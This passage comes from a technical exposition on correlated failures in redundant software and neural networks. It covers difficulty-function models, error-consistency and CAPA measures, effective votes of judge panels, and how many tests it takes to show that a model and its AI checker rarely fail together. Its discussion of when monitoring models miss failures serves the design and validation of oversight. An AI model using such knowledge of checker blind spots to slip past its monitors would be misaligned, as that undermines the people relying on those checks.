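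The model doesn't identify what makes an input hard. θ depends on the population of versions as well as the input, so programmers with other training, or using another language, might make mistakes on different inputs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving cars, therefore goes too far in attributing shared failures to the "inherent" difficulty of the problem.

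### Two methods with different hard inputs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function. For a fixed input, a version from A and a version from B both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaged over inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

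A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To continue the example, suppose each method has θ = 0.5 on its own 1% of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere, and that the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap. Each version still fails on 0.6% of inputs. Both fail on the same input with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001², about 0.0011%, below the 0.0036% expected if their failures were independent. Coverage rises from 58% to 99.8%.

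That result needs almost perfect separation. The table shows what happens if the two sets partly overlap.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 70 times |
| 50% | 0.13% | 35 times |
| 10% | 0.026% | 7 times |
| 1% | 0.0036% | equal |
| 0% | 0.0011% | 0.3 times |

If A and B were independent, 1% of A's hard inputs would also be hard for B by coincidence, because 1% of all inputs are hard for B. If nine-tenths of A's hard inputs are easy for B, joint failures fall almost tenfold, but a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would still underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of seven.

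Negative covariance may be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two experiments. They found a positive correlation for the Knight and Leveson programs and a negative one for an experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues consider the second case rather contrived.

Mixing methods can pay even when the covariance is positive. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, and expanding the square gives

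E[θ_Aθ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The two versions in a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the two single-method pairs are equally reliable, the mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. A developer with no reason to prefer one method should use both.

The advice can fail if one method is better. Suppose B's versions fail on 90% of some other set of inputs and on 60% of A's hard ones. Versions from the two methods fail most often on different inputs, but a mixed pair fails together on about 0.30% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues describe the single-method model as the most pessimistic case, provided the failure rates of individual versions stay the same. But even with equal average failure rates, a mixed pair fails together more often than two A versions if θ_B rises and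 falls on the same inputs as θ_A but twice as steeply.

Majority voting is even less predictable. Suppose there are three methods, A, B and C, and three separate sets of inputs that each make up 1% of the total. All versions from A and B fail on the first set, all from B and C on the second, and all from A and C on the third. Every version fails on 2% of inputs, and so does a vote of three versions from A. A vote with one version from each method fails on 3%, because two of its three versions fail on each set. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to spread methods across versions for certain systems that fail only if every version fails, but they found no simple rule for a vote of three.

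### Forced diversity as insurance

The results so far concern averages, but a regulator has to approve one particular system. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, asked how likely a project is to deliver a pair of versions that fails more often than its requirement allows. Their argument for forced diversity holds even if using different methods doesn't make the mistakes different.

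A pair of versions that fails only when both fail can never fail more often than its better version. In the worst case, the other version fails whenever the better one does, so it adds nothing. Even then, the pair misses the reliability requirement only if both versions miss it. If versions built by methods A and B miss the requirement with probabilities q_A and q_B, and the outcomes of the two projects are independent, the pair misses it with probability at most q_A × q_B.

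If the teams choose their own methods and each picks A with probability α, the corresponding bound is (αq_A + (1 − α)q_B)². With q_A = 2% and q_B = 20%, requiring one version from each method gives a bound of 0.4%. If each team instead picks A or B with equal probability, the bound is 1.21%, mostly because both might choose B. Requiring one of each gives the smaller bound unless the teams choose the better method with a probability above 1/(1 + √(q_A/q_B)), which is 76% here.

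Forced diversity protects developers who don't know which method will turn out badly. A developer who knows that A is better can build two A versions instead, which have a bound of 0.04%, a tenth of the bound for a mixed pair.

Popov and colleagues also examined programs written for a mathematical problem called Factovisors. Of 217 programs in C, 45 were faulty, as were 3 of 29 in Pascal. Pairs drawn without regard to language failed together on at least one test in 2.3% of cases, and pairs with one program in each language in 1.6%. The mixed pairs did better because they always included a Pascal program, and Pascal programs were less often faulty. Their faults were no more varied. When both programs were faulty, 24% of mixed pairs never failed together, compared with about 40% of unrestricted pairs. These percentages are rough because only three Pascal programs were faulty, but the example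 fits the insurance argument better than the hope that different languages produce different mistakes.

### From programmers to training runs

For neural networks, the population is every network that a training recipe could produce. The recipe fixes the architecture, the data source and the training procedure. Each draw from the population selects the data sample, any settings that vary, and the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. θ(x) is the share of these possible networks that get x wrong.

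Littlewood and colleagues thought θ could hardly ever be estimated for programs, since that would take many versions of each. It can be estimated for small networks because training many versions takes little compute. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

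We can calculate how often two networks err together from Jordan's published figures, although Jordan doesn't report it. If a share θ of the runs gets an image wrong, the outcome of one run on that image has variance θ(1 − θ). Jordan adds up these variances and predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points in test accuracy, so the average of θ(1 − θ) over the images is 10,000 × 0.00145², or 0.021. The average of θ is 0.0558, so the average of θ² is about 0.035. Two networks are therefore both wrong on about 3.5% of images, compared with 0.31% if they failed independently.

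When one network is wrong, another trained with the same recipe is also wrong about 62% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be on mislabeled images, and with ten classes the two networks can give different wrong answers. Still, changing only the random seed clearly doesn't produce an independent checker.

Jordan's conclusion that the errors are approximately independent doesn't contradict this, because it is about one network's errors on different images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, 60.7% classified another correctly, and 21.83% classified both correctly, very close to the 21.97% expected if the errors were independent. A checker's coverage depends instead on two networks' errors on the same image.

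Littlewood and Miller's version of the model applies to two networks built with different recipes. It also applies to the driving network f and the stop-sign detector g, although they perform different tasks, because each has its own probability of failing at a given sign. Their failures would be independent or negatively correlated only if the signs that are hard for f were no harder than average for g. But a sign half covered by a branch is likely to be hard for both.

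Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch applied the extended model to image classifiers in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023). They point out that a network's "design choices" result from its architecture, data and optimisation, and that no designer makes them explicitly. That makes diversity harder to force, since a developer can require a different architecture but can't directly require a different way of recognising a stop sign. Their claim that methods with different difficulty functions will have negatively correlated failures is too strong. In the table above, the functions can differ on half of the hard inputs while the failures remain strongly positively correlated.

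They also combined 14 classifiers into all 364 possible trios. Under majority voting, the vast majority of trios were less accurate than their best member. As with programs, variety doesn't automatically make up for weaker members.

### What the average leaves out about one pair

The model predicts the average over all pairs of versions that a developer might have drawn, so two particular versions may never fail together even if every input is equally hard for the population. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which doesn't show that the coin is biased.

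Real pairs of programs vary widely in how correlated their failures are. Popov and colleagues looked at the 162 pairs that combine a Virginia program with an Irvine program from the Knight and Leveson experiment. On average, these pairs failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only 36 had positively correlated failures. In 72 pairs at least one program never failed, and in the other 54 both programs failed but never on the same input. Many of those programs failed so rarely that even a million inputs are too few to tell whether the correlation was really negative.

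Some properties of networks vary little between training runs. Jordan estimates that the CIFAR-10 networks' true accuracy on new images of the same kind has a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. The spread is larger when the inputs differ from the training data. Across a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

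Formal guarantees can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which measures how often a verifier can prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Over ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst networks. These figures show how little an average may reveal about one network, but none of them measures how often a pair of networks fails together. A developer who has chosen a checker has to measure its errors alongside those of the model it will check.

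For the largest models, the population is mostly hypothetical, because nobody trains a frontier language model thousands of times to estimate θ. The formula still explains why two such models might fail together, but without that estimate we can't use it to calculate how likely this is.

### Developments that influence each other

Both models assume that the draws are independent. This fails when an event that might have gone differently affects both developments, a case that Salako and Strigini (2013) studied in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* Similar education doesn't violate the assumption, because a blind spot that all programmers acquired from the same textbook just raises θ on certain inputs.

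Suppose two networks learn from labels written by people who were equally likely to get clear or confusing instructions. On a certain input, a network fails 10% of the time after clear instructions and 50% of the time after confusing ones, or 30% overall. If each network gets its own independently produced labels, both fail with probability 0.3², or 9%. If they share one set, both fail with probability ½(0.1² + 0.5²), or 13%. The extra four percentage points are the covariance that the shared labels create on this input. Salako and Strigini show that the average of such covariances over all inputs is added to the Littlewood–Miller formula.

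How to account for a shared influence depends on the question. If the question is about two networks that will both use a particular existing dataset, that dataset is part of the recipe, so θ already includes its effects and the draws can again be independent. The extra term appears when the question is about datasets in general but both networks receive the same one.

Salako and Strigini prove that when two developments follow the same process, replacing a shared influence with two independent draws from the same source never increases the average joint failure rate, provided everything else stays the same. Giving each network its own freshly collected dataset meets that condition if both datasets are as large as the original. Splitting one dataset in half doesn't, because each network then learns from less data and may make more errors.

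Isolating the teams isn't always best, because a message between them may correct an error in the specification that would have misled both, though it may also spread a misunderstanding. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 partly because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. A manager can also create a useful dependence by requiring the second team to use a different algorithm from the first, and some training methods are designed to do something similar with networks. But if a developer trains f on labels from g, or retrains f until it satisfies g, f and g are no longer separate draws.

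### Testing both versions on the same cases

Testing is a shared influence that developers often introduce deliberately. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, added testing to the model, assuming that every failure during testing leads to a complete repair and that repairs never introduce new faults.

Suppose that half of all versions fail on input x because of the same fault, and that a randomly generated set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing that fault. The outcome depends on which tests each version gets.

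| | One version fails on x | Both fail on x | Second fails, given that the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| A separate set for each version | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| One set for both versions | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Both sets for both versions | 12.5% | 6.25% | 50% |

If two versions have the same fault, testing them on the same test set either exposes it in both or leaves it in both, whereas separate test sets may expose it in only one. Each version is equally reliable either way, but the pair fails together twice as often after shared testing.

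In general, let ξ(x, T) be the probability that a version fails on x after passing through test set T, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the test sets that the developer might have generated. Versions that go through separate sets both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they go through the same one, the probability is

ζ(x)² + Var_T(ξ(x, T)).

In the example, ξ is either 0 or 0.5, so ζ is 0.25 and the variance adds another 0.0625. When the versions come from different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. It could in principle be negative, but Popov and Littlewood don't know under what conditions.

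It still makes sense to run every test on both versions when tests take a lot of work to write and little to run. In the last row of the table, the joint failure rate is the same as with separate testing, but each version's own failure rate is half as high. If the versions failed on x because of different faults, the joint failure rate would fall too, since twice as many tests could catch each fault.

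With networks, a developer might collect inputs on which either model failed and retrain both on them. This matches the theory only loosely, because retraining may not fix a failure and may cause new ones on other inputs. But the same dependence can arise, because neither model is corrected on kinds of input missing from the shared collection. The checker may become more accurate without catching a larger share of the remaining failures.

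Shared testing has its most extreme effect when developers can judge correctness only by comparing the versions' outputs. In back-to-back testing, they run both versions on the same inputs and investigate only disagreements. If versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, the testing never finds a joint failure. Popov and Littlewood show that testing then makes each version more reliable but does not improve the pair. After exhaustive testing, both versions fail on exactly the same inputs, and the pair is no more reliable than either version alone.

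## How are shared errors measured, and how many tests would show that they are rare?

A developer who has chosen a checker can run it and the checked model on the same labelled inputs and compare their mistakes. When both are accurate, how often they agree is a poor measure of shared errors, because they agree on most inputs whatever their errors. If each is right on 95% of inputs, both are right on at least 90%, so they agree at least 90% of the time. The share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong is 90% if they never fail together, 90.5% if they fail independently and 100% if they always fail together.

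### Several measures from one table

Suppose f and g answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

| | g right | g wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f right** | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| **f wrong** | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

On 15 of the 25 questions that both get wrong, they pick the same wrong option.

The joint failure rate is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. If f and g failed independently, the rate would be 10% × 5% = 0.5%, so they fail together five times as often as they would by chance.

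The correlation between their failures, known as phi when each outcome is simply right or wrong, is

φ = (0.025 − 0.10 × 0.05) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.31.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It applies Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement common in the social sciences, to whether each answer is right or wrong. Here f and g are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions. Independence predicts 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. Error consistency is the excess over that prediction, as a share of the largest possible excess:

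κ = (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.29.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or phi. Geirhos and colleagues regard correlation as unsuitable for measuring agreement, while Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi because kappa mixes dependence with how common the errors are. The choice rarely matters much, because both measures are the covariance divided by a positive number. Both are therefore zero when failures are independent, and they are equal when the two models have the same accuracy.

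Both κ and φ are hard to interpret when the two models' accuracies differ. Even if f failed on all 50 questions that g gets wrong, κ would be only 0.64 and φ only 0.69. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ is zero whenever one model makes no mistakes and the other makes some. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In the same paper, with 400 test images and a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, and it is wider for models that are nearly always right, as a good checker should be.

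The remaining measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare hundreds of language models. In the table, the rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%. If both models picked at random among three wrong options, it would be 33%. But some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, which may be the only reason a rate exceeds 33%. The measure also doesn't show how often both models err.

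Whether models choose the same wrong answer matters a lot for voting, because wrong votes do little harm if they are spread across different answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

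Identical wrong answers also distort grading. If a developer uses g's answers as the answer key, f gets credit for 875 right answers and for the 15 errors it shares with g, so it scores 89% when its true score is 90%. The grade is close to the true score only because those 15 undetected errors partly offset the 25 right answers that g marks wrong.

### What CAPA adds

Error consistency treats the ten questions on which f and g chose different wrong options as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that treats them as disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to each option. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

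κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where

c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o,

c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average over questions of 1/(k − 1).

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. So c_obs is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. c_exp is the chance of agreement between two unrelated models that have the same p̄₁ and p̄₂ and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.

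When only the chosen answers are available, one can give each a probability of 1. The table then gives c_obs = 0.89, c_exp = 0.857 and a CAPA of 0.23. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.29 because CAPA does not count the ten differing mistakes as agreement.

Using the probabilities helps when a model rates two options almost equally. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their answers differ although their probabilities are nearly identical. If one model gives them 99% and 1% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their answers match although only the first model strongly favors that answer. Counting matching answers scores these pairs 0 and 1, whereas c_obs is about 0.5 for both.

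CAPA can also understate the danger of a shared error. Suppose a network always gives 60% probability to its preferred option on two-option questions, and that option is right 80% of the time. Two copies of this network make exactly the same mistakes, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.03 because the formula treats their answers as separate random draws. If a checker always acts on its preferred option, a developer should calculate CAPA from the chosen answers.

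### How many votes is a panel worth?

With several checkers, one can ask how many independent ones they are worth. Suppose each of n checkers has errors with variance v, and the average phi over all pairs is ρ. The variance of their average is then v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent checkers it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation (phi) between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer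 than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 votes.

The formula describes the noise in an average but doesn't predict whether a majority will be right. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, while Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges that picked the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies were worth 1.41 votes, and their majority was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs. Five small open models were worth 2.77 votes, but their majority was right on only 70.5%.

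The average correlation between votes can fall even when the votes become less accurate. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where the reversal would make the majority wrong. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. If some judges fail together where the others are right, the disagreement between the two groups can cancel out the agreement within them. The reversal was artificial, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but a developer should check the correlation between each pair of judges as well as the average.

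### Hard inputs, wrong labels and the choice of test set

The Eckhardt–Lee model implies that two models' errors can look strongly correlated merely because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose f and g each fail on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and fail independently within each group. The measured correlation then depends on the share of hard inputs in the test set.

| Hard inputs in the test set | Phi | Share of f's failures that g misses |
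|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.39 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 49% |

The models are the same in every row. Calculating the rates separately for easy and hard inputs, known as stratifying, shows that phi is zero within each group. It also lets a developer reweight the results to match the inputs the system will receive in use. Without reweighting, the measured miss rate may be far too high for everyday inputs if the benchmark is deliberately difficult, or far too low if the benchmark is easy.

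Stratifying requires a measure of difficulty, and the answer depends heavily on the measure chosen. Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 people disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors within the groups left an average phi of 0.06, so difficulty for people accounted for little of the 0.391. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small open models did. Controlling for it barely changed the average correlation between frontier models on one dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

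In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) estimated question difficulty from the answers of the models they were comparing. With this estimate, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models looked almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. With only similar models in the sample, the method had attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

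So the measure of difficulty should come from something other than the models under comparison. Controlling for difficulty makes sense for a researcher looking for blind spots that two models acquired from the same data. A developer relying on g has no good reason to do so, because a failure that g misses does the same harm whether the input was hard for every model or only for these two.

Wrong labels make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose f and g each fail on 1% of inputs independently, and 1% of the labels are wrong. The apparent joint failure rate is then about 1% instead of 0.01%, and phi is 0.49 instead of zero. The same-wrong-answer rate is near 100%, because both models gave the true answer in nearly all of these apparent joint failures.

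Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing 1% to 10% of labels raised their average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is reassuring for their main panel, whose judges were wrong more than a third of the time, but not for models with error rates as low as the labels'. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a public table of 71 models' answers to 13,868 exam questions, includes an election-law question that every model got wrong, according to the answer key. Either the models share an error or the key is wrong, and determining which requires knowledge of the law.

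Rechecking every apparent joint failure by hand removes most of the false ones. But it misses real joint failures where the label has the same error as both models, because the test counts both models as correct. These are especially likely if a similar model produced the labels.

### The number a checker's user needs

Someone who relies on g wants to know how often g misses a failure of f. In the first table, f fails on 100 questions and g is also wrong on 25 of them, so the miss rate is 25% and coverage is 75%. If the system compares the two answers, it also catches the ten questions on which f and g gave different wrong answers, which lowers the miss rate to 15%. When the answer is yes or no, as with a stop-sign detector, two wrong answers are always the same, so comparing them doesn't lower the miss rate.

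In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same quantity for safety systems such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. They call it the probability of failure on demand, because such a system has to act only when something goes wrong in another system. For a checker, each failure of the checked model is a demand.

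Phi alone doesn't determine the miss rate. With p_f and p_g as the two failure rates,

miss rate = p_g + φ √(p_g(1 − p_g)(1 − p_f)/p_f).

For the table, this gives 25%. If f failed on only 1% of questions and g's accuracy and phi stayed the same, g would miss about 70% of f's failures. A useful checker and a poor one can therefore have the same phi.

The developer also needs the false-alarm rate, because a checker that flags everything misses no failures. Here, comparing answers would raise an alarm on 25 of f's 900 right answers, or 2.8%. The developer must also find f's failures without g's help, because testers who look only at cases g has flagged will never see a failure that g missed.

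The miss rate is estimated from only f's 100 failures, not all 1,000 questions, so it is less certain than the size of the test set suggests. The 95% interval around the 25% estimate runs from roughly 17% to 34%.

### Why a rate of one in a million takes three million tests

Suppose a developer runs n tests, chosen at random from the inputs the system will receive in use, and sees no joint failures. If the true joint failure rate is q, the probability of seeing none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n.

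To show that f and g fail together on fewer than one input in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million tests with no joint failure. If one joint failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total. Even a pair that fails together at half the target rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a joint failure.

Running more checkers on the same inputs doesn't enlarge the sample. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. Treating each vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

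Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. They add that a repair can introduce new faults, and that only another long run without failure can rule this out. Retraining f or g raises the same problem, since tests of the old pair may not apply to the new one.

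Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computers make very long simulated tests feasible, and that the limit becomes how far one can trust the test oracle, which supplies the correct answers. Running three million images through two small networks is easy, but somebody has to label them. On a yes-or-no question, labelling only the images on which the networks disagree would miss every joint failure, as back-to-back testing does, because two wrong networks give the same answer. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, three million tests will contain about 300 wrong labels, nearly all of which will look like joint failures of two accurate models.

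### Why multiplying two tested rates does not help

About 3,000 tests without a failure show that f fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, and the same tests can show this for g. If f and g fail independently, multiplying the two bounds shows that they fail together on fewer than one input in a million, with about a thousandth of the tests needed to show this directly.

But the product leaves out the covariance, and the tests don't usefully limit it. If f and g always fail on the same inputs and each fails on one input in 1,000, their joint failure rate is also one in 1,000. The 3,000 tests therefore support a joint rate below one in 1,000, the same limit as for either model alone. Showing that the covariance is below one in a million takes as many tests as measuring the joint rate directly.

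Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about majority votes among three programs. Writing E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the events that each program fails on an input, they start from

P(vote fails) = P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(all three).

Suppose a system takes the majority vote of three programs that run once a second and each fail on one input in a million. If their failures were independent, the vote would fail with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put that probability between zero and about 1%. (The upper limit is really about half that, because the vote fails only when at least two programs fail.) The probability that particular programs fail together cannot exceed the failure rate of the whole system, so in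 a very reliable system these joint probabilities must be very small. Butler and Finelli saw no way to establish that without measuring them directly.

A long test with no joint failures can be misleading. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will most likely see none, and the system will be about a thousand times less reliable than its developers believe. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence where joint failures are common enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can never confirm it for extremely reliable systems.

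Using the miss rate doesn't avoid the need for many tests either. The joint failure rate equals f's failure rate times g's miss rate on those failures, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose f fails on one input in 1,000. To bring the joint rate below one in a million, g must miss fewer than one in 1,000 of f's failures. Showing that takes about 3,000 failures of f, and finding them takes about three million inputs. A developer could produce failures faster with a simulator or by searching for difficult cases, but g's miss rate on those may differ from its miss rate in use.

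Experience with earlier systems adds only a little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has met its reliability target in all n previous uses, someone who began with no opinion about the method should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting the target next time, which is 86% after five successes. This also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and they know of no good way to measure that similarity for software.

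More modest claims are feasible to test. Showing that the joint failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correctly labelled tests with no joint failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that, under British nuclear guidelines, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. In 2011 they rejected a single limit for all systems, because what can be shown depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect.

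## Which shared ingredients make two neural networks err together?

Showing that two networks rarely fail together takes many labelled tests, so a developer needs some idea beforehand of which checkers are worth testing. Two networks may share an architecture, training set, training objective, base model or source of labels, or they may both be very capable. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed. Such experiments are expensive with large models, so much of the evidence about language models comes from comparing released ones, which usually differ in several ways.

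### A new seed or a new architecture

Two networks that differ only in their random seed still share most of their errors. In Jordan's experiment on CIFAR-10, a second network was also wrong on about 62% of the images that the first got wrong.

Changing a model's architecture but not its training data seems to do little to make its errors independent of another model's. Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers of many designs in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. They suggested that this similarity made it harder for models to overfit to a test set that researchers had reused for years.

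These figures also show how often two models fail together. Exactly one of them is wrong on the remaining 15% of images, and on average half of those errors belong to each model. With an average error rate of 24.4%,

P(both wrong) = 0.244 − 0.15/2 = 0.169.

When the first model gets an image wrong, the second is also wrong about 69% of the time, and the average error consistency is about 0.6. All 66 models got the same 4.7% of the images wrong, though some of those images may be mislabeled.

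Mania and colleagues also tested 20 networks from an automated search over architectures for CIFAR-10. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images. The same calculation gives 61%, almost exactly Jordan's figure for a single architecture. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that varying the architecture within such a search makes errors more varied than changing the seed does.

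Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern on images unlike the training data. They tested sixteen convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet. Networks from the same design family made more consistent errors on average, but consistency was also high between families. On line drawings, the most consistent pair was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, at 0.793, although they have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. On the shape-and-texture pictures, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the primate visual system, compared with an average of 0.331 between two people.

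The line-drawing test had only 160 images. Klein and colleagues' 2025 work on the uncertainty of error consistency implies that an estimate from so few images could easily be off by 0.1, so it means little which pair scored highest. The generally high level of error consistency is better supported, because it appears across many pairs and on the 1,280 shape-and-texture pictures.

### Different data and a different objective

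Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared several of these ingredients. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with 82 models that differed from it to increasing degrees. Some differed only in their starting weights, 51 in training settings, 17 in architecture, two in training objective and twelve in training data. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, they mostly used models with accuracy between 74% and 78%.

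They counted the images that exactly one of the two models got right. The count rose in the order just given and was highest for models trained on different data. The gain from combining two models rose with the count. The reference model was right on 76.5% of images, and ALIGN, a model trained on captioned web images, was right on 75.5%. Combined, the two models reached 83.4%.

It is unclear from the study how much of this came from the data. Each step up the scale usually included changes from the steps below, and the models whose errors differed most from the reference model's tended to have both new data and a new objective. ALIGN and CLIP, for example, learned to match images with captions, whereas the reference model learned to predict one of a thousand labels. The objective group had only two models, so the effect of the objective alone remains uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues cite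 a companion study that found surprisingly similar errors in networks trained with and without labels, which suggests that the objective matters less than the data.

A version of CLIP did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's training images were collected independently and in a very different way. Drawing random subsets from one collection changes the training data much less. They cite earlier work in which combining networks trained on such subsets gave no higher accuracy than a single network trained on the whole collection.

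A differently trained model can be useful even if it is less accurate. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was right on 82.9% of images, added only models that scored 77.4% or less, and reached 86.7%. The most accurate candidate may therefore not be the best checker.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues' 2025 comparison of CLIP and ResNet18 is consistent with this. The two models differ in architecture, data and objective, and the published error counts give a correlation (phi) of about 0.17, compared with roughly 0.6 for the average pair of ImageNet classifiers in 2019. Training differences can explain only part of that gap, because the test images were easier and the large difference in accuracy between CLIP and ResNet18 limits how high phi can be.

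### A common base model

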